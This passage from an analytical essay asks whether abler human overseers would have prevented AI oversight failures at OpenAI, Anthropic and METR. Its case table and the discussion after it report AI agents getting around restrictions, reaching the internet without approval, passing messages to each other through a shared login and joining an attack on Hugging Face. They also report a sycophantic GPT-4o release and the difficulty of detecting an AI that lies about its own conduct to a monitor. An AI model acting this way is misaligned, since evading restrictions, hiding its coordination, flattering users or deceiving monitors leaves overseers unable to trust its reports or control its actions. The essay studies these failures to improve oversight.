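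These surveys are also limited as evidence about AI companies. Numeracy is only one part of intelligence, and loyalty to a political party may not affect judgment the way a bonus or a release date does. The participants had very little at stake, whereas an executive has both a stronger motive to believe a test is safe and a stronger reason to find out whether it is.

In one study, presenting the data differently reduced bias without making anyone more able. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, used a similar table about whether towns that relaxed their rules on Muslim prayer rooms had seen more support for extremism. In one version, support had risen in 181 of the 242 towns that changed their rules and in 87 of the 104 that did not. The first count is higher, but the rate is lower, at 75 per cent compared with 84. Explaining how to calculate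 the rates reduced the bias only slightly, even though the explanation included the worked figures. Printing the percentages in the table reduced it substantially.

The same approach might help with alerts, because an alert that quotes an agent's reasoning leaves less room for a convenient interpretation than one that reports only a network scan.

### The documented cases

The table below applies the test to the cases from 2023 to 2026. The replacements are exceptionally able, but no more so than some people already are, and they have the same posts, information, authority, pay and deadlines as the original overseers. The entries are judgements based on incomplete records, and the confidence ratings are guesses at how well each judgement would hold up if the internal documents were released.

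| Case | Point of failure | Likely effect of smarter overseers | Confidence | Would ordinary expertise have been enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI team sees agents misuse a server, May 2026 | Understanding or passing on | Moderate if the team misread it, small if it simply told nobody | Low | Probably, with a rule to report any unapproved internet access |
| OpenAI on-call staff let a test continue, 27 June 2026 | Understanding, possibly willingness | Moderate | Low | Probably, with a clearer rule on when to stop |
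| OpenAI restarts its tests, 7 July 2026 | Understanding | Moderate to large | Medium | Probably, from someone who studies AI behaviour |
| OpenAI executives answer warnings about monitoring, spring 2026 | Willingness | Small | Medium | Yes, staff had already identified the gap |
| Anthropic's tests run with an open internet connection, from January 2026 | Noticing | Small to moderate | Medium | Yes, by checking the connection |
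| Anthropic reviewers dismiss flags on training environments, before April 2026 | Understanding, possibly attention | Moderate | Low | Probably, with more time for each flag |
| OpenAI releases a sycophantic GPT-4o, April 2025 | Understanding | Moderate | Medium | Yes, with a test for sycophancy |
| OpenAI's board dismisses Altman and takes him back, November 2023 | Power, after a lack of information | Small to moderate | Medium | Partly, from lawyers used to such disputes |
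| OpenAI waits to tell Australia of an intrusion, August to September 2026 | Judgement or willingness | Small | Medium | Yes |
| METR relies on an AI to read transcripts, August 2026 | Understanding, though no failure is known | Possibly large | Low | For ordinary errors, given time; perhaps not for detecting a lie |

The last column is the easiest to get wrong, because every precaution looks obvious after the accident it would have prevented. A plain "yes" there therefore means that the company already used the precaution elsewhere, its staff had already proposed or discussed it, or it was a routine check. For example, OpenAI was monitoring chains of thought in many other settings before July, and its staff had been discussing sycophancy before the GPT-4o release. The entry for 7 July is only "probably" because nobody is known to have expected agents on separate tasks to keep cooperating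 after a server was rebuilt.

That entry is also the best argument that smarter overseers would have helped in the Hugging Face affair. An unusually able person with no background in AI alignment might have worked out that the agents would cause the same trouble on a rebuilt server. But OpenAI already employed specialists who might have worked it out too, and asking one of them would have been quicker.

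Some precautions would have helped without anyone having to interpret an alert correctly. OpenAI had deliberately given many of its agents the same login to the package server, and the agents used it to exchange messages. OpenAI removed the shared login from new work after the server failed in July. One of the earliest known attempts to get around the restrictions came from an agent whose task required online files it could not reach. OpenAI says it had not meant to set an impossible task, and checking that a task can be done mostly takes patience.

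The model behind most of the July attack was a research prototype that only a few OpenAI staff used and that the company never intended to release. If that was the model being tested on 27 June, stopping the test would not have directly delayed a product, so misjudgment is a somewhat more likely explanation for that day's decision than deadline pressure. But OpenAI was also testing GPT-5.6 Sol, and its published account does not make clear which model's results anyone was waiting for.

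Four of the rows concern the Hugging Face attack, so they are not independent evidence. But a smarter safety staff would have had several chances to prevent that attack, and a good decision in May, in June or on 7 July might have been enough. Replacing the whole staff would therefore have improved the odds by more than any single row suggests. The benefit would still have been limited, given how the executives replied to the warnings about monitoring. Smarter staff would have sent the same warning, perhaps better argued, to the same people with the same schedule.

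### What this implies for enhancement

Enhancing human intelligence looks like a weak remedy for these particular failures. In five of the ten rows, the likely effect of greater ability is small or could be small. The obstacle in those cases was a schedule, Microsoft's bargaining power, an email that nobody sent, a message that may not have been passed on, or a connection that nobody checked. In most of the other rows, greater ability might have helped, but so would a clearer rule, a specialist or a routine check. A company could introduce any of those within weeks, while a child born today with enhanced abilities could not start work for about twenty years.

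The METR row is different and deserves more weight than its place at the bottom of the table suggests. Nobody can yet reliably tell when a capable AI is giving a false account of its own conduct. If oversight comes to depend on judgements like that, hiring more experts will not solve the problem, and greater intelligence becomes a much more plausible remedy.

In the other cases, the companies could have had abler overseers without enhancing anyone. OpenAI and Anthropic already employed many extremely capable people, most of whom were building products and models, and could have moved a few of them to watching the tests. Both companies showed they could reassign such people quickly when they moved engineers to security work in 2026.
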